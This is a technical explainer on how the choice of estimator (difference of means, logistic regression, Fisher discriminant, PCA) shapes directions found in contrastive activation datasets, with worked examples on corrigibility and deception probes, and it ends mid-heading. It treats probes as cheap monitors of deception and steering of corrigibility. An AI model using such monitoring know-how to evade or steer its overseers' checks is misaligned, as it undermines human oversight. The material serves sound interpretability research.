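# How the estimation method shapes the direction a contrastive dataset defines

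## What does a contrastive dataset leave the estimator to decide?

A language model computes long lists of numbers to predict what comes next in a text. Researchers study these numbers to learn how the model handles a property such as honesty or a behavior such as refusing a request. They often start with a contrastive dataset, which consists of two sets of texts, often in matched pairs. One set shows the property or behavior, and the other shows its absence or opposite. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the numbers, and use them to calculate a single direction, which they take to represent the property or behavior. The estimator is the rule they use to calculate that direction. Researchers use several estimators, which can produce different directions from the same recorded numbers.

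Directions are popular because they take little compute to use. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) points out that scoring a text against a direction takes a fraction of the compute needed to run a second model as a monitor. Adding a direction to a running model can also change its behavior without retraining.

### From a text to a point

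The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model holds a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. Each layer adds its output to that vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) calls this running sequence of vectors the residual stream, which is its common name. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. In Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat (2023), an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

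In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) assembled contrastive datasets for seven behaviors and tested them on Llama 2. One of the behaviors is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct or change it. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak less formally and use more slang. Option A gives consent and option B withholds it. The researchers made two texts from this question, identical except for the answer letter at the end, then ran the model on each and read the activation at that letter. Layer 13 and its neighbors gave the strongest effects in this model, so this example uses layer 13. Each question yields two points, one labeled "corrigible" and the other "not corrigible", so the 290 questions behind the corrigibility direction yield 580 points.

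Pairing the texts this way cancels whatever the two members share, but they still differ in answer letter as well as corrigibility. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by letter, while separation by behavior appears only about a third of the way up the layers (for refusal, suddenly between layers 9 and 10). If consent were option A in every question, the two separations would coincide and no analysis of the labeled points could distinguish them.

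Some contrastive datasets have no pairs. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared their whole collection of texts with passages in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, and averaged over several tokens instead of using one. Researchers also have to choose the layer and token, and Bajwa and Poesio found that the best choices vary with the behavior and the data. A fair comparison of estimators has to use the same layer and tokens for each.

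### Why the labeled points do not fix a direction

With layer and token settled, the researcher has two labeled sets of points and needs to choose one direction. Requiring only that the corrigible points lie further along it than the others is far too weak to determine that choice. The 580 points can differ from one another in at most 579 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,517 dimensions in which they are identical. Adding any vector from those 3,517 dimensions to a direction that sorts the texts correctly shifts all 580 scores by the same constant. The new direction therefore sorts these texts exactly as well as the old one, even though the two can be nearly perpendicular.

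More texts would shrink this freedom, but a choice would remain, as a toy model whose activations have just two numbers shows. Two texts without the behavior sit at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and their partners with the behavior sit at (1, 0) and (3, 2). Each partner differs from its text by exactly (1, 0), so (1, 0) is a natural direction for the behavior. But the classes interleave along it, with the texts without the behavior scoring 0 and 2 and those with it scoring 1 and 3. Along (1, −1), which is the first number minus the second, the texts without the behavior both score 0 and those with it both score 1, so the classes separate perfectly. The four points spread out most along roughly (0.75, 0.66), which mainly tracks the difference between the first pair of texts and the second. The labels don't determine which of these three is the direction of the behavior.

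The main estimators are, in a line each:

- The difference of means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. It also goes by the names mass-mean direction, DiffMean and contrastive activation addition.
- Logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, fits one weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and the weights form the direction.
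- The Fisher discriminant adjusts the difference of means for the within-class covariance, meaning the way activations vary, and vary together, among texts that carry the same label.
- A principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The vectors may be the activations themselves or the differences within pairs.
- Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) swaps an activation's component along a candidate direction for the value from another input, and adjusts the direction until the model's output changes as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

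In the toy model, the difference of means gives (1, 0), a classifier that puts the widest possible gap between the classes gives (1, −1), and the principal component of the activations gives (0.75, 0.66). Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, wrote several of these rules in one notation over the same pairs, so only the rule changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a difference of means depends only on the centers of the two classes, while logistic regression optimizes its classification over all the training points. DAS needs the model's response to an intervention, which the labeled points don't contain.

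### Reading, steering and removal

Reading a direction means projecting an activation h onto it. If the direction is a vector w scaled to length 1, the projection gives a single score, w·h, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Panickssery and colleagues computed this score for a refusal direction at each token of a reply that declined to help hack a friend's Instagram account. Phrases like "I cannot help" scored positive, and the words describing the hacking scored negative.

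Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs, so that h becomes h + a·w, where a sets the strength. On 50 corrigibility questions not used to make the direction, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.64 without steering. Adding the direction at layer 13 raised the average to 0.91, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.20.

Removal subtracts the activation's component along w, so that h becomes h − (w·h)w and every text scores zero. If the behavior then disappears, it seems to have depended on that component.

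A direction can be good for one of these and poor for another. Removing (1, 0) from the toy data leaves only the second number, which is 0 and 2 in both classes, so the classes become identical. Removing (1, −1), the better detector, leaves the classes distinct, because the two numbers still add up to 0 and 4 in one class and to 1 and 5 in the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point in causal terms. A probe tests decodability, meaning whether the activation predicts the label, while an intervention tests for an effect on the output. Evidence of decodability does not justify a claim about effects.

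### Comparing two directions

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. For (1, 0) and (1, −1), which are 45 degrees apart, it is 0.71. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates a real relation. Even at a cosine of 0.8, however, two directions are 37 degrees apart. The 2026 paper *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports an average cosine between logistic regression and the difference of means of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model.

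AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a direction detects a behavior. It is the probability that a random text with the behavior scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the toy data, the AUROC along (1, 0) is 0.75 because the text with the behavior scores higher in three of the four possible pairs. In the fourth, it scores 1 and the text without the behavior scores 2. Along (1, −1), the AUROC is 1.

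Neither number predicts what steering will do. Bajwa and Poesio built deception directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the difference of means and logistic regression, and both reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. They then pushed the model along each direction while it read honest transcripts, and asked it whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. A score of 0 means the push did not change the answer, and 1 means it moved the answer by the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. With a push of twice the distance between the class averages, the difference of means scored 1.53 and logistic regression scored 0.13.

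Different directions can also have similar steering effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed a difference of means and a principal component from the same 50 pairs, for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers that scored the steered outputs found only small differences. The outputs would also look alike if both directions had weak effects, so this result doesn't show that either one steers strongly. It therefore takes separate evidence to show that two directions differ, that they flag different texts, and that steering with them has different effects.

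### Different targets or too few texts

In statistics, an estimator is a rule, and an estimate is what the rule returns on the available data. The estimand is the direction the rule would return with unlimited data from the same source. Joshi and colleagues instead define the estimand as the quantity that would answer the researcher's question, and the estimator as a procedure for approximating it. The two usages agree only when the researcher starts with a question and chooses an estimator to suit it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, notes that a dataset does not determine its own estimand, since the same observations can be used for description, prediction or causal contrast. With contrastive pairs, the choice of estimator often determines the estimand by default. For example, a researcher who computes a difference of means has chosen the average shift as the target,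 perhaps without meaning to.

Two estimates can thus disagree for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One reason is sampling noise, which more texts would reduce. Suppose that each of the 4,096 numbers varies independently among texts with the same label, with a standard deviation of one unit, and that the true class averages lie 10 units apart. With 290 texts in each class, the difference of means would have a cosine of only about 0.88 with the true difference. With 2,900, the cosine would be about 0.99. It should be higher for real pairs, because the content they share cancels. Some of the disagreement between any two estimators is noise of this sort.

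Adding more texts does not remove a disagreement between methods that have different targets. Copying the toy data a million times would still leave (1, 0) and (1, −1) 45 degrees apart. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes conditions that separate this kind of disagreement from the kind caused by limited data. If each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and both clouds have the same covariance, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant share an estimand. They can still disagree when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because a probe with almost no penalty on its weights then approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes. This disagreement disappears as the data grow. The disagreement between the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means generally remains, because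 it comes from the within-class covariance, and more data only make the estimate of that covariance more exact. It vanishes in special cases, such as when activations vary equally in every direction.

Im and Li prove that, of all fixed shifts, the mean of the pairwise differences brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. The proof needs almost no assumptions about the data. But the theorem doesn't settle which target is right, because it ranks estimators by that distance alone, and a researcher who wants a reliable detector has no particular reason to minimize it.

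### The procedure as a definition

The phrase "the corrigibility direction" gets its exact meaning from the pairs, layer, token and estimator used to produce the direction, because there is no formula for corrigibility to check it against. This makes it an operational definition, one that fixes a concept by the procedure that measures or produces it. Hardness is an example from engineering. If one laboratory scratches a material and another presses a steel ball into it, then on a strict operational reading they have defined two properties with the same name.

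A direction that steers behavior successfully still depends on the method used to estimate it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-of-means directions with random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated prompts to the same degree. The difference-of-means directions moved behavior by 0.124 on average on the paper's scale, while all the controls stayed near zero. The effect is therefore specific to the direction, but the paper notes that this does not make the direction the model's unique representation of the behavior. Another estimator might find a different direction that passes the same test.

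A researcher could keep the 290 corrigibility questions, the model, the layer and the token, but replace the difference of means with a logistic regression. If the procedure is the definition of corrigibility, the researcher has now defined something else under the same name. If corrigibility is something that already exists in the model, both estimators are ways of measuring it, and one may be less accurate. A difference between the two resulting directions that shrinks as more texts are added supports neither view. Only a difference that would remain with unlimited data raises the question of whether changing the estimator alone changes what the researcher has defined.

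## Why do a difference of means and a trained classifier point in different directions?

A trained classifier adjusts for how texts with the same label vary, but the difference of means does not, so the two usually point in different directions.

### The two formulas

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the texts that show the behavior, and μ₀ the average of those that don't. The difference of means is D = μ₁ − μ₀. If we score each text by projecting its activation onto a direction w of length 1, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·D, which is largest when w points along D.

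Even a wide gap can give poor detection if the scores within each class spread more widely. The within-class covariance S measures that spread with a matrix that has one row and one column for each number in the activation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of those numbers among texts with the same label. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two numbers tend to rise and fall together. If the two classes have different covariances, S is their average, weighted by class size. The scores along w have within-class variance w·Sw.

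The Fisher discriminant maximizes the squared gap relative to this variance, (w·D)²/(w·Sw). The solution, up to scale, is w = S⁻¹D. Multiplying D by the inverse of S reduces the relative weight of the components along which texts with the same label vary a lot.

### A worked example

Suppose that each activation is a pair of numbers and that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. The class means differ only in the first number, with D = (2, 0). Within each class, both numbers have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so S = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. The inverse of S is [[5, −4], [−4, 5]] divided by 9, so S⁻¹D = (10/9, −8/9), which points along (5, −4). Its cosine with D is 5/√41, or about 0.78, so the two directions are about 39 degrees apart.

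The discriminant gives the second number almost as much weight as the first, although the second number has the same average in both classes. A nuisance feature, one that varies among the texts but is unrelated to the label, can explain why. Suppose the behavior is corrigibility and the nuisance is formality. Formality adds the same amount to both numbers, with variance 4, and each number also has independent noise with variance 1, which gives the matrix S above. The second number then contains no information about corrigibility, but it roughly measures formality, so subtracting part of it from the first number cancels much of what formality added.

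The table compares three directions, scaled so that the class averages always lie 2 apart.

| Direction | Variance from formality | Variance from noise | Total variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), difference of means | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.74 |
| (1, −0.8), Fisher discriminant | 0.16 | 1.64 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| (1, −1), full cancellation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.84 |

The AUROC is the chance that a random text with the behavior scores higher than a random text without it. If the gap is g and the total variance is v, the difference between the two scores has mean g and variance 2v, so the AUROC is Φ(g/√(2v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Subtracting the whole second number would remove formality completely but add more noise, so the discriminant subtracts only four-fifths of that number.

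The discriminant tilts away from D because formality overlaps with the behavior, as its direction, (1, 1), is 45 degrees from D. If formality affected only the second number, the covariance would be zero and the discriminant would point along D. Shuffling the second number among texts with the same label would also remove the covariance without changing the class averages, so a discriminant computed from the shuffled data would point along D too.

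*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where a second feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. The difference of means recovers the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the second feature. Marks and Tegmark also found that difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's answers. To detect true statements in new texts from the same source as the training texts, they multiply the difference of means by the inverse covariance, which gives the Fisher discriminant. They call both versions mass-mean probes.

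Their condition about the source matters because the cancellation works only while the nuisance affects the two numbers as it did in the training data. Suppose in a new collection, formality raises the first number and lowers the second, so that the covariance is −4. The discriminant's AUROC falls to 0.64, while that of the difference of means stays at 0.74.

Steering along the discriminant also reduces formality, a side effect that its score as a detector doesn't show. The discriminant (5, −4) equals 4.5 times the corrigibility vector (2, 0) minus 4 times the formality vector (1, 1), so adding it to a running model moves the activation toward corrigibility and away from formality. Subtracting the formality vector improves detection, but it causes an unwanted change in steering.

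The example favors the difference of means in one respect, because formality is unrelated to the label. Neither formula can separate a behavior from another feature that varies with the labels. If the corrigible texts were also more formal, by one unit on each number, D would be (3, 1), 18 degrees from the true shift of (2, 0). The discriminant would be (11, −7), 32 degrees off on the other side.

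### Why logistic regression can share the discriminant's target

Logistic regression models the log-odds of the label as w·h + b, where h is an activation. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a text has the behavior and the probability that it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the observed labels as probable as possible, without computing S.

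For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, this assumption is correct, and the weights are S⁻¹D. The log-density of a class with average μ is −½(h − μ)·S⁻¹(h − μ), plus a constant. Subtracting one class's log-density from the other's cancels the h·S⁻¹h term, which is the same for both, and leaves h·S⁻¹μ₁ − h·S⁻¹μ₀ = h·S⁻¹D, plus a constant that depends on the averages and the class sizes. Logistic regression without a penalty therefore estimates the same quantity as the discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker add that under these conditions no score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC than h·S⁻¹D.

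If the classes have different covariances, the h·S⁻¹h terms no longer cancel. The true log-odds then contain squares and products of the entries of h, which no weighted sum of those entries can reproduce. Logistic regression finds the linear rule with the lowest average loss, and the direction of that rule need not be S⁻¹D.

### When the training texts separate perfectly

The corrigibility data have far fewer texts than dimensions. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that some linear rule almost always separates the training texts without error in such a dataset. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, because doubling the weights of a perfect rule always makes the observed labels more probable.

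The direction of the weights can still converge. A text that scores m on the correct side of the boundary contributes log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to the loss, which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. As the weights grow, the texts nearest the boundary therefore account for nearly all of the loss. For weights of a given length, the loss is then lowest in the direction that puts those texts as far from the boundary as possible. This is the maximum-margin direction, which was (1, −1) in the previous section's four-point example. A probe with a very small penalty approaches it for the same reason.

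Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that training without any penalty also leads to the maximum-margin direction when the data are separable. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. It converges to this direction so slowly that the loss can be close to zero while the weights are still changing direction. Im and Li show that the first step from zero weights points close to the difference of means. A probe that starts from zero weights and stops training early may therefore have a direction somewhere between the difference of means and the maximum-margin direction, so the number of training steps is part of the estimation method.

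Having so few texts also causes a problem for the Fisher discriminant, which requires the inverse of S. An S computed from 580 texts in two classes records variation in at most 578 dimensions, so it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix to S. As that multiple shrinks, the direction approaches the part of D that lies outside all the within-class variation in the sample. Along that part, all training texts with the same label have the same score. New texts will vary there, so this direction can be far from the discriminant that unlimited data would give.

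### Filters and patterns

The same disagreement arises in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is the weights that extract a signal from the recording channels, while a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0) because the signal is absent from the second channel. A surgeon who used the filter's weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

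The weight on an irrelevant channel can even exceed the weight on the relevant one. In another of their examples, the classes have averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the two channels are negatively correlated within each class. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The Fisher discriminant points along (1, 2), so it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

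Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear filter has a unique corresponding pattern. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of all the data, ignoring labels. Each entry of Cw is the covariance between one channel and the filter's output.

Applying this to the discriminant gives back the difference of means. If p is the share of texts with the behavior, the overall covariance is C = S + p(1 − p)DDᵀ. The second term comes from the distance between the class averages, and DDᵀ is the matrix that turns any vector v into (D·v)D. Therefore

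C(S⁻¹D) = D + p(1 − p)(D·S⁻¹D)D = [1 + p(1 − p)(D·S⁻¹D)]D.

The bracket is a positive number, so the result points along D. In the corrigibility example with classes of equal size, C is [[6, 4], [4, 5]], and multiplying it by (5, −4) gives (14, 0). So the discriminant is the filter for the behavior, and the difference of means is its pattern.

Regression gives the same two vectors, depending on which variable is predicted. Predicting the label y from the activation h by least squares gives weights along S⁻¹D. Predicting h from y gives a slope of Cov(h, y)/Var(y), which is exactly D when the labels are 0 and 1. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026), a comparison of methods for steering image models, lists this slope as a pattern-based method, separate from the difference of means. It also lists a method that subtracts the mean of all the data from the mean of the positive class,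 which gives (1 − p)D, where p is the fraction of examples in the positive class. After scaling to length 1, all three methods give the same direction, so agreement among them would not be independent support for it.

Haufe and colleagues stress that a pattern is only as good as the filter it is computed from, since the formula converts any filter, including a bad one. The identity above also requires the exact discriminant, so multiplying a maximum-margin probe by C generally does not return D. Neither a pattern nor a probe is evidence that a direction affects the model's output.

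### What changes when the coordinates change

The two directions coincide exactly when multiplying D by S only rescales it. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition, but channels with unequal variances would still receive different weights, so equal variances are needed too. Whitening the data meets both conditions. It multiplies every activation by S^(−1/2), the inverse square root of S, so that within the classes the numbers have variance 1 and no covariance, which makes their covariance matrix the identity. In the example, S^(−1/2) is [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] divided by 3, and it turns D into (4/3, −2/3). Multiplying by the inverse of the identity changes nothing, so the difference of means and the discriminant both point along (2, −1).

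The two directions differ again when they are mapped back to the original coordinates. A push is a displacement, so it is mapped back like an activation, by multiplying it by S^(1/2) = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. This turns (2, −1) into (3, 0), which lies along D. A detector is a set of weights, which must be multiplied by S^(−1/2) to keep every text's score the same. This turns (2, −1) into (5/3, −4/3), which lies along the discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker apply a similar pair of rules when they carry directions from one model to another.

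Pushing along D therefore has the same effect in any coordinates, apart from a choice of strength, and so does reading along S⁻¹D. But reading along D and pushing along S⁻¹D both depend on the coordinates. For example, reading along D gives an AUROC of 0.74 in the original coordinates and 0.85 after whitening, with the same texts, labels and model. Researchers who report that one direction detects better than another, or that the angle between them is 39 degrees, are implicitly using the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations.

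Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed the causal inner product, which uses the model itself to choose coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it as a change of coordinates at the model's last step, where the probability of each next token depends on the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. Multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all text vectors by the transposed inverse of A, leaves every probability unchanged, so the model's outputs do not determine which coordinates to use. Park and colleagues use the covariance of the token vectors to choose coordinates in which those vectors are white, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

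This adds a rule for translating between the vector used to read a concept and the vector used to change it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the result as a single geometry for probing and steering. But Park and colleagues whiten the token vectors rather than a contrastive dataset, so their coordinates do not generally make D and S⁻¹D point the same way. Their construction also concerns the model's last step, while researchers usually steer in the middle layers and add the vector in the original coordinates.

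*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) divides the claim that models represent concepts as directions into a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If a model and a whitened copy of it count as the same, the angle between a push and a detector is not a property of the model.

### The smallest average error

Im and Li's theorem, that the difference of means is the best fixed shift from negative activations to their positive partners, rests on a short calculation. Let δ be the difference between a positive activation and its negative partner, which varies from pair to pair. Adding a fixed shift v to the negative activation leaves an error of δ − v. Writing E for the average over pairs, the average squared error splits into two parts:

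E‖δ − v‖² = E‖δ − D‖² + ‖D − v‖².

Setting v = D removes the second part, and no fixed shift can reduce the first. The same split holds after any invertible change of coordinates, so whitening would not change the answer. The answer does depend on using squared error, since minimizing the absolute error in each coordinate would give the median difference instead.

The best fixed shift can still fit the pairs poorly. If half the pairs differ by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3), then D is (1, 0), and adding it lowers the average squared error only from 10 to 9. Im and Li caution that the shift may not be best for each pair, and that outliers can differ greatly from it.

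A more serious limit is that the theorem measures error in activations rather than behavior. The later layers may respond strongly to one component of an activation and hardly at all to another, so a shift with a small error in an influential component can do worse than one with a large error in a component that has no influence. The theorem weights all components equally, so it would give the same shift for two models with identical activations at one layer, even if their later layers were completely different.

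### The worst case for an edit

In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gives an argument for the difference of means that involves the model's response. Suppose the model computes its own version of the concept as a linear score, β·h plus a constant, and a researcher doesn't know β. The labels may be noisy, or the model may use a related concept rather than the researcher's. The argument assumes only that the model's score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. Belrose calls such a predictor admissible.

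Every admissible predictor has β·D > 0. If β·D were zero or negative, texts with the behavior would score no higher on average than texts without it. For the usual convex loss functions, replacing each score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. Moving both averages to a common value cannot raise it either, because they are equal or in the wrong order. This gives a constant guess that does at least as well as the predictor, so the predictor is not admissible. Conversely, any β with β·D > 0 becomes admissible with a suitable scale and constant.

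Adding a unit vector u to the activation changes the model's score by β·u. If u points along the difference of means D, the change is positive for every admissible β. If u points in any other direction, the change is negative for some admissible β. The difference of means therefore maximizes the worst-case effect.

This protects against a push that lowers the model's score, which can happen in the corrigibility example. Suppose the score uses β = (1, 2), which is admissible but detects the behavior poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. A push of length 1 raises the score by 1 along the difference of means D, but lowers it by 0.47 along the discriminant. If the score instead uses β = (5, −4), the same push raises it by 6.4 along the discriminant and by only 5 along D.

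The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, because some admissible predictors give D almost no weight. It also allows for models that detect the concept barely better than chance, though a researcher may have good reason to think that a capable model does much better. It assumes a linear score, but the layers above an edit are nonlinear. The argument is most convincing for small edits to a model when we don't know how the model detects the concept.

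### Erasure uses both directions

Belrose's two results on admissible predictors also show when linear classifiers cannot detect a concept. No β can satisfy β·D > 0 when D, the difference between the class averages, is zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. At least one does whenever D is not zero. Erasing the information that linear classifiers can use therefore means making the class averages equal.

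*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, short for least-squares concept erasure, that achieves this while changing the activations as little as possible on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as three operations: whiten the data using the overall covariance C, remove one direction, and undo the whitening. With two classes, multiplying these out gives

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·D)]D,

where μ is the average of all the data and w = S⁻¹D. The discriminant determines how much to subtract from each text, and the subtraction runs along the difference of means.

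In the example, with class averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), this edit replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second. Both classes then have an average of (0, 0), and the edit keeps the information about formality in the first number that the second number can predict. The average squared change is 2.8. Removing the component along D, which sets the first number to zero, also makes the averages equal, but the average squared change is 6. *MidSteer* claims that ordinary steering to erase a concept is formally equivalent to LEACE.

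A researcher who knows every text's label can make an even smaller edit. A second post from EleutherAI shows that the optimal edit for classes of equal size adds ½D to each text without the behavior and subtracts ½D from each text with it. In the example, the average squared change is 1. Because this edit depends on the label, it can leave information that a nonlinear model can use. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

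Equal class averages don't remove all linear information about the behavior either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a score can remain informative under AUROC, which depends on how the texts rank, not on expected loss. For example, if the texts without the behavior score 0, 0 and 3, and those with it all score 1, both classes average 1. But the AUROC is 0.67, because a text with the behavior outscores a text without it in two of every three pairs.

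## What do principal components find in the same pairs?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variation, whether or not it separates the labels, so it captures the behavior only if the behavior varies more than anything else in the data. Several different calculations are called PCA, and the directions they produce from the same pairs can differ by more than 40 degrees.

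### Four calculations with one name

PCA usually begins by subtracting the average of the vectors from each one, a step called centering. It then finds the unit vector w with the largest average squared projection, which after centering is the variance along w. This w is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the direction the matrix stretches most. Without centering, the matrix gains an extra term mmᵀ, where m is the average vector, so a large m pulls w toward its own direction.

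As before, δ is a pair's positive activation minus its negative one, and its average is D. Let Σ be the covariance of δ from pair to pair. The four calculations differ in the vectors they use:

- PCA of all activations pools both classes, centers them on their overall average and ignores the pairing. It returns the top eigenvector of the overall covariance C.
- Centered PCA of differences subtracts D from every δ and returns the top eigenvector of Σ.
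- Midpoint-centered PCA subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, which leaves δ/2 and −δ/2.
- Sign-flipped PCA multiplies about half of the differences by −1 before centering.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) include the midpoint version in EasySteer, a software framework for steering. The midpoint version's vectors come in opposite pairs, so their average is zero and centering changes nothing. The result is the top eigenvector of Σ + DDᵀ, the same as PCA on the differences without centering. Sign flipping gives the same result in large samples, because reversing a difference leaves δδᵀ unchanged and the average of the flipped differences is close to zero, so centering changes almost nothing.

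The sign flip comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which popularized PCA for reading and steering language models. To find a direction for honesty, its method runs the model on the same statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest, subtracts one activation from the other, and flips the sign of every second difference. For concepts such as utility, it subtracts the activations of unlabeled texts from each other. The order within each pair is arbitrary, so the differences already have mixed signs.

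Later descriptions often leave out the flip. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) and Im and Li both describe the method as PCA of the differences. *Dialz*, a steering toolkit (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), gives the uncentered calculation and calls its result the first principal component. Standard PCA routines center their input, so a reader who runs one on the unflipped differences gets a different direction.

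### Centering can remove the behavior

Im and Li consider an ideal dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v. The difference of means returns v. Centered PCA of differences subtracts v from every difference, which leaves only zeros, so it finds no direction.

If we reverse half of the differences, the vectors are v and −v. Their average is zero and all their variation lies along v, so PCA recovers the direction of v exactly. Im and Li's objection that PCA is undefined in the ideal case is correct for the formula they give, but it doesn't apply when half of the differences are reversed.

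The flips have to be roughly balanced. If we reverse a share q of the differences, the centered calculation uses Σ + 4q(1 − q)DDᵀ. The factor 4q(1 − q) is 1 when q is one half and 0 when all the signs agree. *Representation Engineering* reports that 5 to 128 stimuli typically suffice. With five pairs, random coin flips give all five the same sign one time in 16. Reversing every second difference avoids this.

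### Why labels must fix the sign

The vectors w and −w have the same squared projections, so PCA does not determine which one points toward the behavior. Adding a corrigibility direction with the wrong sign would make the model less corrigible. Xu and colleagues project both classes onto w and reverse it if the positive class scores lower on average. This is equivalent to checking whether w·D is positive, so the difference of means determines the sign. In one test of truthfulness, *Representation Engineering* found the direction from unlabeled data but used 25 labeled validation examples to choose the sign and the layer.

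Labels used this way can't correct a bad direction, because they only determine whether to use w or −w. In the previous section's example, half the pairs differ by (1, 3) and half by (1, −3). Their average difference D is (1, 0), but PCA returns (0, 1) with or without centering, because the second coordinate varies far more. The two classes have the same average score along (0, 1), so neither sign is right.

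### Matching the pairs changes the answer

In the corrigibility example with classes of equal size, the principal component, which is the top eigenvector of C, is about (0.75, 0.66). It lies 41 degrees from D, which is (2, 0), and close to the formality direction (1, 1), because formality is the largest source of variation. The Fisher discriminant subtracts formality and lies on the other side of D, about 80 degrees from the principal component. As a detector, the principal component has an AUROC of 0.64, lower than both the difference of means and the discriminant.

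Suppose we pair each corrigible text with a random text from the other class. The variation of the two texts adds up, so Σ is 2S, or [[10, 8], [8, 10]]. Centered PCA of differences returns (1, 1), the formality direction, which is 45 degrees from D. Because centering removes D, the result would be the same if corrigibility had ten times the effect or none. Without centering, the matrix is [[14, 8], [8, 10]] and the result is 38 degrees from D.

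If instead both texts in each pair are equally formal, formality cancels in the difference. Only the independent noise remains, with a variance of 2 in each number, so Σ is [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. Adding DDᵀ gives [[6, 0], [0, 2]], whose top eigenvector points exactly along D. Centered PCA finds the same variance in every direction, so on a finite sample the direction it returns would depend on random variation in the noise.

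| Method | Angle from D, random pairs | Angle from D, pairs matched on formality |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0° | 0° |
| Fisher discriminant | 39°, away from formality | 39°, away from formality |
| PCA of all activations | 41° | 41° |
| PCA of differences, centered | 45° | undefined |
| PCA of differences, uncentered, midpoint-centered or sign-flipped | 38° | 0° |

If imperfect matching removes half of the formality variance from the differences, the uncentered result lies 32 degrees from D. The angle falls to 11 degrees if matching removes 90 percent. The centered result stays at 45 degrees as long as any formality variance remains.

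Shuffling the partners would turn the matched dataset into the random one without changing any text or label. The difference of means would stay the same, because the average of the pairwise differences doesn't depend on which texts are paired. The same is true of the discriminant, ordinary logistic regression and PCA of all activations. Only PCA of differences uses the pairing, so its performance on one dataset is weak evidence of how well it would work on another with looser or tighter matching.

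### When a nuisance alternates between pairs

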